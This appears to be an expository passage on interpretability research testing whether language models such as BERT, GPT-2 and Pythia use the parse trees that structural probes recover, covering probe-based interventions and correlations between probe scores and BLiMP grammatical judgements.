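Tucker and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2021 on a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. A typical item was "The women and men who were desperate bribed the judge. Who was desperate?", where the answer could be everyone or only the men. The probes recovered trees well, and the edited vectors contained the intended parse, but the answers did not consistently follow it. The researchers suggested that the model might not use the syntax their probes found.

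Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, gave another explanation for why editing a vector through a probe may leave the model's prediction unchanged. Suppose a model stores the parse twice, as (1, 1) for one reading and (−1, −1) for the other. A probe needs only one of the two numbers, so it might learn to use only the second. Editing the vector through this probe turns (1, 1) into (1, −1). If the model's later layers use only the first number, the prediction stays the same even though the model depends on the parse.

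The 2022 study therefore trained its probes with dropout. A probe that used only the second number would have no information whenever dropout set that number to zero, so training spreads the weight over both copies. The edit then changes both, giving (−1, −1), including whichever copy the model uses.

To show that BERT has such copies, Tucker and colleagues split each 768-number word vector in half and estimated how much information each half contains about the word's depth. The estimates are in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

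| Model | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| BERT fine-tuned on questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| BERT fine-tuned on inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Either half of the vector reveals nearly as much as the whole, so a lot of the information is redundant. But Pimentel and colleagues' argument also applies to half a vector, so even a network with random weights could pass this test. The table therefore doesn't show that each copy is easy for a probe or a later layer to use.

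The interventions are better evidence of whether a model uses the trees. All the 2022 models were versions of BERT-base, and all the probes had three layers. In plain BERT, depth probes had little or no effect without dropout and a much larger effect with it. In the question-answering model without dropout, distance probes had only a small effect on sentences like "I saw the men and the women were tall", and depth probes gave noisy results. With dropout, both kinds of probe shifted the answers in the predicted direction. The effects were smaller for questions about relative clauses and about who had the telescope in "The girl saw the boy with the telescope". Dropout made the probes worse at recovering trees, so the probe with the best parsing score isn't necessarily the best one for finding out what a model uses.

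Tucker and colleagues also used the method to correct answers. They wrote 288 questions about sentences such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green", where the verb's number shows what was green. Moving the vectors at layer 4 towards the correct parse improved the model's answers, usually by more when the probe had more dropout. This is stronger evidence that the model uses parse trees than a shift between two acceptable answers, because the correct parse supplied information that the model had failed to use and that was needed to answer correctly.

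The models fine-tuned on inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, never changed their predictions by more than one percentage point. For every item in the ambiguity test, they predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, whatever the parse. The researchers suspect that the models learned to ignore syntax, but the test may also have been too uniform to reveal any effect.

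### Editing partial parses in GPT-2

Eisape and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, which has to predict the next word before the sentence is complete. Their probes follow a parser that keeps a stack of words whose links are still unfinished. At each point the parser either takes in another word or links the top two words on the stack. The geometric probe bases this choice on tree distance:

P(take in another word) = σ((d − τ) / β)

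Here *d* is the probe's distance between the top two words on the stack, τ is a threshold, β sets how sharp the decision is, and σ turns the result into a probability. If *d* is large, the words probably aren't linked, so the parser moves on. If the parser links them, the probe's depths determine which word is the head. A second probe feeds the same two vectors into a small neural network, with no assumption about distance. A third has no explicit stack and uses the vectors of all earlier words.

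For a sentence beginning "Even though the band left the party", the researchers changed the vectors towards one parse and measured the probability GPT-2 gave to continuations that fit each parse. Edits through the neural-network probe worked in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. The effect was largest at layer 2 of the small model, where continuations such as "went on" became about eight times as likely after an edit towards the parse that fits them. (The paper equates this with 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be a factor of about 20.) The researchers describe the effects as small in absolute terms. Edits through the geometric probe and the probe without a stack did not have the expected effect.

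The geometric probe's failure is the most important result for structural probes. GPT-2's predictions depend on information about the parse, but this experiment gives no evidence that they depend on tree distances. Redundant copies are a less likely explanation for the failure than in the 2021 study, because the probes used for the edits were trained with dropout. But the geometric probe parsed less accurately than the neural network, so its edits may have moved the vectors in less relevant directions. In BERT, too, non-linear distance probes had larger effects than linear ones. A model could use syntax without using the linear geometry that Hewitt and Manning described.

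### Features that decide between two readings

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, objected that the probe used by Eisape and colleagues assumes a mechanism that a language model is unlikely to have. They started from sparse-autoencoder features instead, mainly in Pythia-70m, a small left-to-right model. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma means that the politician signed the bill, while *was* makes the bill the subject of a new clause. For each feature they estimated how much the difference *m* between the probabilities of the comma and *was* depends on it:

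effect ≈ a × ∂m/∂a

where *a* is the feature's strength. The formula approximates what would happen if the feature were set to zero, and averaging the slope over several strengths between zero and *a* makes it more accurate.

They found 65 influential features for this type of sentence and labelled them by hand. Features in early layers mostly detected particular words or reflected shallow heuristics, while many in later layers had a syntactic meaning, such as "object noun" or "end of a subordinate clause". Most of the active features supported one reading, but some supported the other, so the model seems to give weight to both. The selected features scored 3.48 at reproducing the full model's preference, where 1 would be exact, so some important features are missing.

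These are per-token features that affect predictions, and explaining their effect doesn't require distances between words. But they don't replace the tree, because a feature such as "object noun" doesn't identify the verb the noun belongs to. The model may not need that link in sentences with only one possible verb. Repeating the experiment on sentences with several verbs would test whether the model also uses it.

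Researchers have since intervened in larger models but measured other outcomes. Chen and Chin conclude from a 2026 experiment with swapped verbs that the structure is causally active among the models' representations, but they leave open whether the models' behaviour depends on it. Diego-Simón and colleagues changed a model's answers, but the relations they edited were facts stated in a description, not links in a parse tree.

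### Probe scores and grammatical judgements in 32 models

If models use the trees that probes find, models with better trees might make better grammatical judgements. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test suites with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair differ minimally, and only one is acceptable. For example, "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" is acceptable, but the same sentence with *aggravates* is not. A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

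For each of 32 models, they chose the layer with the best UUAS on the Penn Treebank and used that layer's distance probe to parse the acceptable sentences. They then fitted a line through the 32 points:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × UUAS

The slope β₁ was 0.133, so models with a UUAS 10 points higher scored about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average. The relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), and the adjusted R², the share of variation the line explains after correcting for sample size, was 0.049. A version of the probe made of a rotation and a scaling gave almost the same result. For a probe trained to pick out each word's head, the slope was zero.

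Of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement, the choice between words such as *himself* and *herself*, correlated significantly with the distance probe's scores (adjusted R² of 0.268). To check whether such a correlation reflects syntax, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe on word similarity. For pairs of words with the same part of speech, it learns a linear map that makes the distance between their vectors match the distance between their vectors in GloVe, a fixed-vector method like word2vec. A model with generally better vectors might do well on both this task and BLiMP, regardless of how well it represents syntax.

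The control probe's scores did not predict overall BLiMP accuracy, but they correlated with accuracy on irregular verb forms (adjusted R² 0.299) more strongly than the distance probe's scores did with accuracy on anaphor agreement. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into a single correlation. The distance probe's correlation with anaphor agreement remained significant after they added the control to the regression (p = 0.040). The correlation on irregular forms may also be more than chance, since choosing between *broke* and *broken* could depend on how well a model's vectors distinguish individual words.

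They also looked at single links in four of the hardest test suites. In the example above, the key link joins *prints* to *aggravate*, because identifying *prints* as the subject lets a model choose the plural verb. In three of the four suites, the probe's success on the key link matched most models' success on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time.

A match rate near 50% is easier to interpret with some arithmetic. If the probe finds the link with probability *p*, the model judges the pair correctly with probability *q*, and the two are unrelated, the match rate is

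pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When *q* is one half, this is one half for any *p*. On suites where models do little better than guessing, one would therefore expect a rate near 50% if the link had no bearing on the judgement. If the model and the probe were each right 90% of the time, the rate would be 82% even if the two were unrelated, so the same rate can mean different things on easy and hard suites. At the level of whole sentences, only 8 of the 67 suites had significantly higher UUAS on correctly judged pairs in at least five of the 32 models.

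### What a missing correlation can show

These results are good evidence against using UUAS to rank models by grammatical ability, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. The overall correlation is about 0.28, and with 32 models it would have to exceed about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.04 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a gain of 3 points on BLiMP for every 10 points of UUAS.

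Even a correlation of zero between UUAS and BLiMP accuracy wouldn't rule out that the models use their trees. Two models could rely on syntax equally and have the same BLiMP accuracy but very different UUAS, if one stores syntax in a form that a linear map can recover well and the other stores it in a curved form. The layer where the probe does best on newspaper text may differ from the layer where a model uses the tree to choose a verb. UUAS also counts every link equally, although a minimal pair often depends on one link or none.

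A strong positive correlation would not have shown that clearer trees cause better judgements, because larger or better-trained models might have both, which is why the study needed a control probe. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene in the models, and they write that with mostly negative results there was no correlation to investigate for causes. But an intervention doesn't require a correlation. Eisape and colleagues changed the predictions of GPT-2, one of the 32 models Agarwal and colleagues studied, by editing its partial parses.

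One could combine the two approaches by editing the key link in all 32 models, using probes trained with dropout, and measuring how much each model's preference for the correct verb changes. If the size of the effect varied between models but was unrelated to UUAS, probe scores would be a poor guide to how much a model relies on its trees. If the edits had no effect in most models, even with several kinds of probe, that would be much stronger evidence that models encode parse trees without using them than the missing correlation is.
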